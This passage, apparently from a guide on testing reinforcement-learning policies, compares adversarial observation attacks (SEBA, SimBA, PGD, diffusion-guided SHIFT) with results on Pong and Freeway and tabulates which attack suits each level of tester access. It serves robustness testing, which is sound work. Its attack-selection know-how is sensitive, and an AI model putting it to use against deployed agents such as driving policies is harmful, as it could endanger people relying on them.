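SEBA also left the agent with less reward than SimBA did on every task. Training SEBA took 160,000 simulator steps and 800,000 policy queries, compared with four million of each for OPTIMAL. Without the world model, SEBA needed 800,000 simulator steps and lowered reward by about as much, so the world model mainly saves simulator steps.

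SEBA needs no queries after training, so it suits a policy that acts in real time much better than finite differences do. Its training takes 800,000 queries, which is enough for full central-difference estimates on only 19 of these images. The same number would let SimBA attack 2,000 decisions at 400 queries each, so SimBA needs fewer queries for a test shorter than that.

SEBA was less effective on Atari games. It reduced a Pong policy's score from 21 to 3, so the policy still won on average. The strongest white-box attack in the comparison reduced the score to −21. A large training budget doesn't guarantee that a learned attacker will find the worst perturbation.

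### When a small change leaves the meaning intact

All the image attacks with a small ε are also limited in how much they can change the content of a scene. A perturbation of 15/255 adds visible noise to a street scene but does not move the pedestrians. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that some defences seem strong only because small-norm attacks barely change what an image means.

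The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The model is trained on ordinary play to generate plausible next frames, then steered towards frames that make the policy choose an action with a low value in the true state. SHIFT can remove a pedestrian from a crossing or add a car to the game Freeway. One version, SHIFT-O, keeps the false frame close to the real recent history, while another, SHIFT-I, continues an imagined history. Both use the policy and its Q-function for steering, so SHIFT isn't a black-box attack.

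The attack was tested on DP-DQN, a Freeway policy that uses its own diffusion model to remove perturbations. An undefended policy scored 34.1 without an attack.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

SHIFT does more damage here, but the PGD result is weaker evidence than it looks. A budget 15 times as large changed no more actions, which can be a sign that the attack failed. If the gradients through the denoising step were poor, harmful small perturbations might still exist.

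SHIFT and PGD also test different failures. If a perturbation leaves the pedestrian visible and the car drives on, the policy has responded wrongly to an image that contains the information it needs. If the pedestrian is missing from the image, even a perfect policy would drive on. Making the policy less sensitive to its input can't fix the second failure. That requires another sensor, or a check that detects when a person disappears between frames.

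Passing a test at a small ε is therefore evidence only of robustness to small disturbances, which are just one kind of false observation. SA-DQN had guaranteed actions in Pong at ε = 1/255 in tests by Nie and colleagues, but a Pong policy trained with the same method scored −21 under SHIFT-O. A tester with a simulator can check for this weakness without a diffusion model by rendering the scene with an object moved or missing and giving the policy that image.

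### Matching the test to the access

The query counts below are per decision. If more than one row applies, running attacks from several of them gives a stronger test, because the attacks can fail for different reasons.

| What the tester has | Suitable attack | Preparation | Policy queries per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | PGD with exact gradients, plus a search without gradients | None | A few hundred for the search |
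| Scores or continuous actions, few inputs | PGD with central differences | None | 2d per step |
| Scores or continuous actions, images | PGD with SFD or random directions, plus SimBA or a genetic search | None | A few hundred to tens of thousands |
| Discrete actions only | HopSkipJump, aimed at a harmful action | An observation that causes that action | Thousands for an image |
| A runnable policy, a simulator and rewards | A trained attacker, or SEBA for images | Hundreds of episodes, or hundreds of thousands of queries | None |
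| Recordings and a matching environment | The attack by Fan and colleagues | Training three models | None |
| A matching environment only | PGD on a surrogate | Training at least one policy | None |
| Only the ability to alter observations | Random noise and fixed rules, such as always reporting the maximum | None | None |
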